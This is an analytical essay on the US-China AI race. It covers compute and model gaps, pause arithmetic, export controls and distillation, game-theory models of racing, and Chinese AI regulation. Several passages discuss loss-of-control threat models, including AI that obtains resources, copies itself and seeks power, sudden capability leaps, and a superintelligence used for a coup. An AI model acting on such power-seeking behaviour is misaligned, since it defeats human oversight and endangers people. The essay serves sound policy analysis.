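The Institute for Progress had estimated that the US advantage would be 31-fold if no chips were sold or smuggled to China. Its December 2025 report on the H200 replaced that figure with a range of 21-fold to 49-fold, depending on how one rates the speed of Nvidia's newest chips. The wide range is a reason to treat Alexander's tenfold figure as a rough guide.

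Individual data centres show a similar difference. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Comparing two sites can't give the ratio between the countries, but it suggests that China is still short of chips despite its plentiful electricity.

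### The gap between models

Chinese models are closer to American ones than the year or two we would expect from compute alone. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, on which every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four to fourteen months.

More recent figures are mostly at the lower end. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Mozilla report gave the same figure for China's open-weight models.

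Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound smaller. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7% ahead in March. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3%. China Daily is a Chinese state newspaper, but its figure is in line with the others.

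A difference of 3% in a test score could represent a few weeks of progress or most of a year, depending on how hard the remaining questions are. A gap expressed in months is easier to interpret, but the estimate still depends on the method. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model seldom has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. The gap therefore depends on whether the Chinese model is compared with the American model that scored just above it or the one just below. scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through each country's results and measure the distance between the lines.

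The trend may now have reversed. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that export controls and American companies' efforts to stop copying might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. A reasonable estimate of the US lead in December 2026 is therefore four to nine months.

That is less than Alexander's conversion predicts. Copying probably explains much of the difference, and Alexander says that advances in one country soon reach the other. Another reason may be that several American companies train frontier models. Each has only part of the national total, so the best American laboratory's advantage over the best Chinese one could be much smaller than the national advantage.

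### Spending the lead on a pause

Alexander has shown that the United States can adopt disclosure laws without losing its lead. But people who argue from extinction risk want strict regulation, which could delay American AI by months or years. He concedes that campaigners might one day win rules strong enough to slow it substantially, and that the danger of losing to China would then be a relevant objection. His figure of 9.8 therefore doesn't support the case for the United States stopping AI development alone.

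The Sanders-Casar bill would pause American work on any system above 10²⁵ training operations, a scale Chinese companies can also reach. While the pause lasted, American companies' extra chips would give them no advantage in training.

A country that is ahead can still stop for a while. Suppose China is *L* months behind, the United States halts development for *P* months, and China advances during the halt at a fraction *v* of its usual speed. Then

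lead left = *L* − *vP*

| Lead at the start | China's speed during the pause | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Full | US ahead by 1 | China ahead by 2 | China ahead by 8 |
| 7 months | Full | US ahead by 4 | US ahead by 1 | China ahead by 5 |
| 7 months | Half | US ahead by 5.5 | US ahead by 4 | US ahead by 1 |
| 9 months | Full | US ahead by 6 | US ahead by 3 | China ahead by 3 |
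| 18 months | Full | US ahead by 15 | US ahead by 12 | US ahead by 6 |

If the United States leads China by seven months, a six-month pause would cut its lead to one month. But nobody knows the lead that precisely. If it is four months, the same pause would put China two months ahead, and if it is nine, the United States would still be three months ahead. A government determined to stay ahead would have to plan for the low estimate, so it could pause for only about three months.

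How much a pause improves safety depends on when it happens. At the illustrative rate used earlier, a 1% chance per year of solving alignment, there is about a 0.5% chance of solving it during a six-month pause. A pause helps much more in Nick Bostrom's scenario, in which safety research speeds up sharply once AGI exists. At his rates, a four-month pause before AGI would lower a 50% risk of extinction to about 48%, while the same pause just after AGI arrives would lower it to about 33%.

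On those assumptions, the United States should save its lead for when a pause would be most useful. But people might not recognise that moment, and the lead could disappear while they wait. If alignment will take decades, even a two-year lead is far too short, and the United States would need either an agreement that includes China or some other way of slowing Chinese development.

A halt to training would use up the US lead in models but not its lead in chips. If American companies kept building data centres during the pause, they could train much larger models afterwards and perhaps overtake China again. Falling a few months behind would then do less harm, unless those months were decisive. But a sudden jump in capability after the pause would itself be dangerous. A moratorium on data centres, like the one Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March, would avoid the jump,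 but the US would also lose some of its lead in chips.

### Whether China would slow down too

Everything in the table depends on how fast China would advance while the Americans stood still. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) say this is the right thing to ask about. They want American companies to slow down together even if no deal with China is possible. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own compute, talent and data from what they get from the United States, including through smuggled chips, espionage, and American models that help with their research. They focus most on distillation, the training of a model on another model's answers, because it probably contributes a lot and companies could limit it.

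According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts, collect answers from American models in bulk, and use them to reproduce abilities that cost far more to develop. A former researcher at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said that laboratories use this method, called distillation, to avoid building their own supply of training data. Anthropic sells the models that these laboratories copy, so it has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

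Events in November gave some idea of how much Chinese developers depend on American technology. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that new American chip rules, along with OpenAI and Anthropic's tighter blocks on distillation, were delaying GLM-5.5, the Chinese company Z.AI's next big model. Moonshot, another leading Chinese laboratory, usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects to need twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

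If doubling the time between releases means halving the speed of progress, Moonshot's case would fit the table row in which a twelve-month pause still leaves the United States a month ahead. But the time between releases is only a loose measure of progress, and other Chinese companies may depend less on foreign data centres. Moonshot would also be slowing down because it had lost access to American technology, and an American pause wouldn't have that effect by itself.

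A pause might not slow Chinese developers at first, because they could keep copying existing American models until they caught up. Suppose half of China's progress comes from copying, and the United States pauses for a year with a seven-month lead. Chinese developers would draw level after seven months and advance at half speed for the other five, finishing two and a half months ahead. That is better for the United States than finishing five months behind, as it would if China kept its full speed throughout, but worse than the one-month lead it would keep if it had blocked the copying from the start. Anyone who wants a unilateral pause should therefore also want strong controls on access to American models.

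If spies copied the best American model during a pause, the United States would lose its lead in a day. Alexander argues that safety rules help preserve the lead, because SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect unreleased models, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. He thinks these benefits might even outweigh the rules' small drawbacks, leaving the United States further ahead than it would be without them. He also argues that modest rules now could prevent a disaster that would frighten the government into imposing much harsher ones.

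Strange Loop Canon is more skeptical. It notes that companies already guard their models carefully because they are worth billions of dollars, and it doesn't think theft accounts for China's progress. Distillation also gets around this kind of security, because the copier can ask the model questions instead of breaking in. SB 53's reporting rule probably helps a little against spies and hardly at all against distillation.

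### Making the lead longer

A country can also prepare for a pause by increasing its lead beforehand. *2028*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, describes two possible outcomes. In the first, the US government puts a stop to smuggling, closes the gaps in its export controls and punishes distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, so China gets nothing comparable to that year's best models until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the government does too little, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use faster, and its companies sell cheap AI to much of the world.

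Anthropic argues that a close race makes safety harder, because companies rush their models out and governments fear that rules will put them behind. With an 18-month lead, the United States could stop for a year and still be six months ahead, even if China never slowed down. Anthropic's paper doesn't propose such a pause. Anthropic wants the lead mainly so that democracies can set the rules, and its figure of 12 to 24 months for the lead isn't derived from a model. The policies it recommends would also hurt its competitors.

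The most obvious gap in the controls was remote access. American law restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could legally rent the same chips in other countries. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models this way in Southeast Asia. In July, Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic wanted tighter controls because Chinese rivals were catching up quickly through distillation.

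In November, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, announced a rule against using data centres in third countries to get around the ban. The announcement came a few days after Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia. Huang had faced scrutiny over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

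The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide significant compute to Chinese companies. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip power. An Nvidia H100 rates about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them. The biggest models need tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips, so the rule also covers projects far smaller than a frontier training run. Operators can't avoid it by dividing the work among linked sites.

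The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so the full effect won't be visible before 2027. Smugglers who ignored the old controls can also ignore the new ones, and when Alexander was writing, the bureau had only about $50 million a year to stop them.

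The main argument against export controls is that they push China to make its own chips sooner. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, which supported regulation and was written soon after GPT-4 appeared, argued that the American lead was large enough for the United States to adopt safety rules and stay ahead, but granted in a footnote that the controls might encourage China to build a chip supply chain without the United States. Huawei has made progress since then, and in December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling a substantial share of live traffic for one of its models. But running a finished model is easier than training a new one, and Anthropic cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model at the time on banned American chips.

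Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began. It cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Institute for Progress found that China makes very little of the fast memory that AI chips need. When engineers took Huawei's AI chips apart, they found processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea that Huawei had stockpiled. Chinese regulators have also tried to create demand for Chinese chips by forbidding companies to buy some Nvidia chips, so selling more to China might not slow its chip industry much.

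Some critics add that a shortage of compute forces Chinese researchers to become more efficient. Alexander says these critics drop the argument when he asks whether much stricter safety rules would make American researchers more efficient too. Anthropic argues that a shortage also slows the search for better methods, because researchers find them by running experiments, which takes compute.

The controls probably give China some extra reason to become self-sufficient, but it would want to be anyway, and the chips it lacks today matter more if AGI comes soon. In the February 2026 survey of people who work on existential risk, the median respondent gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2033. Alexander expects China to compete seriously on compute from about 2035. If both are right, the controls would hold China back in the years before AGI. If AGI comes in 2045 instead, they could hasten the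 end of the American lead.

Alexander thinks China would then probably have much more compute than the United States, because it has more factories and energy, and its government could make Huawei sell chips at almost no profit. Nvidia's profit margin on advanced chips is about 90%, so an equally good Chinese chip might cost a tenth as much. The Institute for Progress wants to try to delay this with a ban on sales of the remaining machines that China uses to make advanced chips. Alexander says he knows of nobody with a great plan for the United States if superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2035.

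## When racing is the better choice and when it is not

A country that leads in AI can race to protect its lead or give some of it up for safety. The better choice depends partly on what its rival does, and the rival faces the same decision. Game theory is the mathematics of choices like these, and a few simple games are enough to work out which beliefs about AI make racing sensible.

### The arms race and the suicide race

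Grace uses invented numbers to describe an ordinary arms race. A country loses one unit by building weapons. If one country ends up with more weapons than the other, it takes everything the other has, worth ten units. The first number in each cell is the result for country A, and the second is for country B.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| A builds | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

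If country B holds back, country A gains 9 by building and nothing by holding back. If B builds, A loses 1 by building and 10 by holding back. A does better by building in either case, and so does B. Both therefore build and lose 1 each, though neither would lose anything if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to hold back are unreliable because each country gains by breaking them.

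Grace then changes one rule so that if anyone builds, everyone loses 10 units. Each builder still loses an extra unit. In this "suicide race", a country that builds always loses 11, while a country that holds back loses 10 at worst, so no country has a reason to build, even if its rival is building. Grace compares building to eating sand, which the whole world avoids without a treaty.

Few people are certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, so Grace also considers a game in which building it has a 50% chance of doing so. The expected results are halfway between those of the other two games.

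| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Now A should do whatever B does. A does better if both countries hold back than if it builds alone, and it does worst if it holds back while B builds. This is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but will each run after a hare if they expect the others to leave. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither country gains by being the only one to change course.

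The same rules give the boundaries between the games. If building kills everyone with probability *p*, a country that builds alone can expect 9 − 20*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 45%. If both build, each can expect −1 − 10*p*, which is better than the −10 from holding back when *p* is below 90%. But Grace points out that the numbers are made up and that extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of the research. The boundaries below include a version in which extinction is a loss of 100 units.

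| Cost of extinction | Always build | Copy the rival | Never build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | Risk below 45% | 45–90% | Above 90% |
| 100 units | Risk below 8% | 8–90% | Above 90% |

The more people dread extinction, the easier it is for two countries to both hold back. But the upper boundary doesn't move, because these rules assume that a second builder adds no danger once the first is building. So at any risk below 90%, a country that is certain its rival will race should race too.

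That assumption is doubtful. Suppose the rival's project has a 50% chance of killing everyone, a second project raises this to 55%, and extinction counts as a loss of 100 units. The second country's expected loss is then 56 units if it builds and 55 if it holds back. Here, a five-point increase in risk is enough to make racing a mistake, even against a rival that will never stop.

### The Manhattan trap

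In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to acquire AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against such a project from its supporters' own assumptions. Supporters believe that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. They also assume that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

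A Chinese government that believed these things would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with hackers or conventional weapons. The United States could avoid an attack if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then China wouldn't be racing either. Such enormous data centres would also be hard to hide. China might hold off if it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety.

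Spying makes the problem worse. If Chinese spies can steal the results, the project won't produce much of a lead. If they can't, China has more reason to attack.

Even without a war, the conditions that would make superintelligence decisive would also make it hard to control. Katzke and Futerman argue that gradual progress would spread to other countries before anyone gained a decisive advantage, so the advantage would have to come from a sudden jump in capability. Such a jump would leave very little time to check whether the old methods of control still worked. And if the Americans did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over the rest of their country, which would make a coup much easier.

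The risk of war is an extreme case of what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. A country arms itself for protection, its rival feels less safe and arms too, and both become less secure even though neither wanted a conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that AI is especially likely to create a security dilemma. Governments can count missiles and planes, but they can't easily measure a rival's AI, so each might overestimate its chances in a war or fear that the other is about to pull far ahead.

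Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a country would attack to prevent this. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a visible burst of self-improvement in a rival's AI might look just as threatening. The United States and China might also fight over Taiwan anyway, and a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from there.

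In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a plan much like Amodei's, in which the United States would use part of its lead for alignment work. Rendall and colleagues reply that this works only if China does not attack while the United States is pulling ahead, and then either China accepts American safety rules or the United States can overthrow its government without unacceptable harm. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use the lead for safety.

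Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against people who expect a sudden, decisive breakthrough. It is much weaker against people who expect gradual progress and want American companies to stay ahead for ordinary economic reasons. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and distinguish a general lead in technology from a race to superintelligence.

### How much trust restraint requires

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability *t*, holding back is worth 10*t* points on average and racing is worth 2*t* + (1 − *t*), so holding back is better when *t* is above one-ninth, or about 11%.

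Grace's figures for a 50% risk also produce a stag hunt, but under them a country should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will. Both sides in the argument about China could therefore agree that the situation is a stag hunt and still disagree about whether to race. Verification would help by raising *t*, and the inspectors' job would be much easier if a country needed to be only 11% sure.

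Even a government that cares only about its own survival might endanger humanity by racing. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is close to superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as extinction. It therefore builds, because it prefers a 10% chance of disaster to a 20% chance. It would stop if an agreement reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

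Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a loss of control has to seem before a government holds back. They give a racing country's AI a 15% chance of catastrophe and a restrained country's AI none. A safe victory is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. For two evenly matched countries, their formulas give these results:

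| Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence | Always race | Copy the rival | Always hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6–8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Moderate | *C* below 0.8 | 0.8–2.2 | Above 2.2 |

Uncertainty favours restraint because neither country can be confident that racing would bring victory. A lead affects the two countries' incentives in opposite ways. Suppose uncertainty is low and one country is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning an equal contest. The leader should always hold back once *C* is above about 1.4, since it will probably win anyway. But the country behind should keep racing until *C* reaches about 3.6, even if the leader has slowed down. By this reasoning, a large American lead would make restraint easier for the United States and harder for China.

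Roussel and colleagues describe restraint as a moratorium, but in their formulas a country that pauses can still win, and the AI it builds is always safe. This is closer to slow, careful development than to a halt, and it probably makes restraint look too attractive. The model also assumes both governments consider a catastrophe equally bad, which Roussel and colleagues list as a limitation. Some of their evidence that governments are growing more worried is also out of date, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

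### How competition wears away safety

Besides choosing between racing and holding back, a developer can race a little less carefully than before. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

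A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When *μ* is small, even a weak team can win by taking risks.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the safety levels at which no team would gain by changing its own. Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the best team leads the next by Δ. The second team could overtake by reducing its safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its AI would then succeed with about that probability. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It will stay behind as long as

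*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader can therefore be only as careful as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.4 and full enmity, its AI has a 40% chance of being safe. With half the enmity, the same lead gives it an 80% chance. Halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead, so an effort to extend the American lead could make AI less safe if it made China much more hostile.

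Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability and teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. The chances of disaster below come from their formulas with *μ* set to 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |
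| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, half enmity | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because each has to worry about more rivals. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at one half, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

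More surprisingly, the model is always safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. This is awkward for people who want the United States and China to be more open with each other, though Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust. Because the danger comes from knowing about capability, countries might still benefit from sharing safety methods while keeping quiet about how far ahead they are.

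The model assumes that no one can stop and that a team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough. Someone who thinks alignment is unsolved would reject the second assumption. A wide lead and friendly rivals don't much help a developer that doesn't know how to make its system safe at any speed.

### A worked example

Suppose a country is deciding whether to race to build AI. It values a safe AI of its own at 1, a rival's safe AI at 0.2 and extinction at 0. It has an 80% chance of winning if it races and a 30% chance if it holds back. If humanity survives, racing is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, and holding back is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. The overall value of each option is its figure multiplied by the chance that humanity survives under that option.

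| Extinction risk if the country races | Risk if it holds back | Value of racing | Value of restraint | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 0.42 | 0.31 | Race |
| 95% | 85% | 0.042 | 0.066 | Hold back |
| 95% | 92% | 0.042 | 0.035 | Race |

As with the costs of regulation, the ratio between the two chances of survival matters more than the difference. Restraint has to multiply the chance of survival by at least 0.84/0.44, or about 1.9, to make up for the smaller chance of winning. It triples the chance of survival in the middle row, from 5% to 15%, but multiplies it by only 1.4 in the top row, from 50% to 70%.

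With these values, someone who gives humanity a better than 52% chance of surviving a race should always race, because restraint would have to multiply that chance by about 1.9, which would take it past 100%. Much of the disagreement about China is therefore about the odds of survival, as the dispute between Amodei and Yudkowsky suggested. But pessimism about surviving a race isn't enough to justify restraint. In the bottom row, restraint hardly improves the odds, so the country might as well try to win.

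Grace built a model in which restraint is better than racing even though AI is fairly safe. An unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, plus a 7% chance of locking the world into a mediocre state. The rival puts all its effort into speed, and a country that puts all its effort into safety has no chance of winning. Focusing on safety is still that country's best choice, because half of its safety work also benefits the rival, and getting the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than a chance of finishing first with an unsafe system.

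The result depends on the small difference between the countries in Grace's example, where a rival with an aligned AGI has only a 5% chance of spoiling a future that the other country would have got right. If a rival's AI is worth 0.95 instead of 0.2 in the worked example, an increase of less than 3% in the chance of survival is enough to make restraint worthwhile. The result also depends on whether the rival would use the safety research, which is far from certain in a hostile race.

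### A rival's AI compared with extinction

The figure of 0.2 for a rival's safe AI therefore matters as much as the odds. Lowenstein, who preferred a dictator's AI to one that nobody controlled, would have set it above zero even if the rival were Hitler or Pol Pot. People would at least still be alive, and a cruel government might eventually change.

The physicist Arthur Compton took a similar view during the Second World War, when scientists considered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote his conclusion that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

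Others think a future under the wrong government could be worse than extinction. One reader of Lowenstein's post feared suffering on an astronomical scale, and pointed to China's treatment of the Uyghurs and to the poverty and forced worship in North Korea. A dictator with superintelligence might no longer have to worry about death, rebellion or disloyal soldiers, so the tyranny could be permanent and spread far beyond one country.

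Some people might also use such power to make others suffer on purpose. In an online survey of just over 1,000 people in several countries, about 16–19% of Chinese and 10–14% of American respondents consistently supported making some people suffer unbearably forever. One of the researchers warned that such surveys are unreliable, especially on questions this abstract. But if the results are even roughly right, this danger exists whichever country wins.

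*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025), a forum post by someone who was neither American nor Chinese, asked why so many people assumed that American AGI would be better. Some readers answered that American courts, newspapers and elections would restrain anyone who tried to seize power with AI, and that voters could change course if the first years went badly. Another thought the Communist Party would share the wealth more fairly than a country run by billionaires. A critic replied that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that he has treated minorities in Xinjiang worse than the United States has treated its own citizens.

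Readers also argued that China does less safety research and would hide its accidents. These are reasons to expect a higher risk of extinction from Chinese AI. They are not evidence about how good life would be if the AI worked, so using them to lower the 0.2 as well would be double counting. Another reader doubted that anyone really chooses between American and Chinese AGI, and thought the usual choice is whether China gets it three to six months after the United States or six to twelve.

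The value of one's own AI is also uncertain. If Katzke and Futerman are right that an American superintelligence could end American democracy, a safe victory might be worth much less than 1. The difference between winning and losing would then be smaller, and so would the reason to take risks to win.

The table below keeps the chances of winning from the worked example and changes only the value of a rival's safe AI.

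| Value of a rival's AI | Risks of 50% and 30%: race | Hold back | Risks of 95% and 85%: race | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.455 | 0.045 | 0.098 |
| 0.2 | 0.420 | 0.308 | 0.042 | 0.066 |
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.210 | 0.040 | 0.045 |
| −0.2 | 0.380 | 0.112 | 0.038 | 0.024 |
| −1 | 0.300 | −0.280 | 0.030 | −0.060 |

If a rival's AI is worth 0.5, restraint is slightly better even for the person who puts the risk of racing at 50%. The pessimist's answer changes to racing once that value falls below about −0.05, so racing is clearly better for them at −0.2. A fairly small chance of a terrible outcome could lower the value that far. For example, a rival's AI with a 90% chance of being worth 0.2 and a 10% chance of being worth −3 has an average value of −0.12, which makes racing better for the pessimist. Someone who thinks some futures are worse than extinction could therefore favor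 racing even when the odds of surviving it are very low.

This way of thinking could lead governments to take enormous risks. Rendall and colleagues cite Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Armstrong and colleagues left out teams with an enmity above 1, meaning those that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Such teams would be even less willing to let a careful leader win.

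At −1, restraint is worth less than extinction. A higher chance of survival makes it even worse, because the rival wins in most of the futures where people survive. Someone with these values has good reason to oppose unilateral restraint, but also has a lot to lose from racing, which still leaves a 20% chance that the rival wins if humanity survives. A mutual pause that held would keep the rival from building superintelligence.

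## What China says and does about the risk

How much a country risks by holding back on AI depends on what its rival would do, and many Americans think they know what China would do. In *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson describes an argument he often hears, that America must slow down before it builds something that escapes human control, but can't unless China slows down too, and China won't. He adds that many people in the AI industry tell him they aren't experts on China and then defend a strategy that depends on understanding China.

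### What companies must do

Since 2022 the Chinese government has restricted its AI companies by regulating one kind of product after another, mostly through the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees internet censorship.

| Subject | In force | Main duties | Political duties | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | File details with the government, protect minors, create no fake accounts | Promote "mainstream values" | Not covered |
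| Deepfakes | January 2023 | Register users, label output, prompt users to get consent before editing someone's face or voice | Dispel "rumours" and report them | Not covered |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and file with the regulator | Uphold "core socialist values" | Not covered |
| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2025 | Mark output visibly and in the file's data | Few directly | Not covered |
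| AI agents | May 2026, as guidelines | Detect, block and recover from improper actions | Few directly | Named as a risk |

The first two sets of rules mix ordinary consumer protection with censorship. Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn* argues that a democracy could borrow some provisions, such as the requirement to label deepfakes. But the rules also require companies to "actively transmit positive energy", a euphemism for censorship that Xi Jinping favours. Such vague wording lets officials choose which companies to punish.

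Companies have ten working days after launching a service to file its recommendation algorithm, so filing alone hardly delays a launch. Under the stricter rules for generative AI, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion has to assess the chatbot's security and file it with the regulator. In practice, the company waits for the regulator to accept the filing before opening the chatbot to the public.

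A technical standard from February 2024 describes the assessment. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it shouldn't answer. The standard lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and the leaking of trade secrets, but the list doesn't include a system escaping its operators' control.

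This is in effect an approval rule, but it hasn't kept Chinese chatbots off the market. According to a ChatGPT answer quoted in *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?* (Cowhig, 2026), 748 services had national filings by the end of 2025. The figure needs checking against the regulator's own announcements.

For someone worried about extinction, the most important provision of the 2023 rules is the exemption for companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a very capable model and use it for AI research without going through the assessment. Amodei's proposal to test American models before release has much the same gap.

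The guidelines on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, address the danger more directly. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that they list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They also call for developers to get better at intervening when an agent misbehaves, and for users to keep the final say over its decisions. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment describes the change as a move from regulating what AI says to regulating what it does, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

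Guidelines are weaker than regulations with penalties, but a binding standard may follow. *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* (2026) ("Mastering AI, this thousand-mile horse"), a People's Daily commentary by Meng Fanzhe (孟繁哲), mentions a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents. The verb it uses for the standard, *xiada*, can mean that officials have only ordered somebody to draft it. China still has no general AI law, though a senior Foreign Ministry official said in August 2026 that the government was speeding up its research into one.

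### A framework that names the danger

Loss of control is much more prominent in the national AI safety governance framework, which experts drew up under the CAC's guidance. The first edition, published in September 2024, did not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. A year later, the second edition added that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. It also adopted the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development.

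This is close to Yudkowsky's reasoning for expecting extinction. The framework treats it as a possibility to prepare for and gives no probability, but Chinese regulators have clearly considered the danger.

The third edition came out in September 2026, within days of Amodei's call for a slowdown. The News International reports that, according to the researcher Gabriel Wagner, the edition covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks using frontier models, and recursive self-improvement. Wagner sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government "than people might assume".

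The framework describes risks and recommends ways to deal with them. It isn't a law, so a company that ignores a recommendation breaks no rule unless regulators have also put it into a regulation or a mandatory standard. Regulators have adopted some of its ideas. Loss of control, for example, entered the framework in 2024 and the agent guidelines in 2026. If recursive self-improvement also takes two years, Chinese companies won't see official guidelines on it until 2028.

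Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments and include a role for independent researchers in testing open models. The Straits Times notes that China hasn't proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic wants. China has an AI safety institute, but the Carnegie Endowment wrote in June 2025 that the institute faced "substantial domestic challenges".

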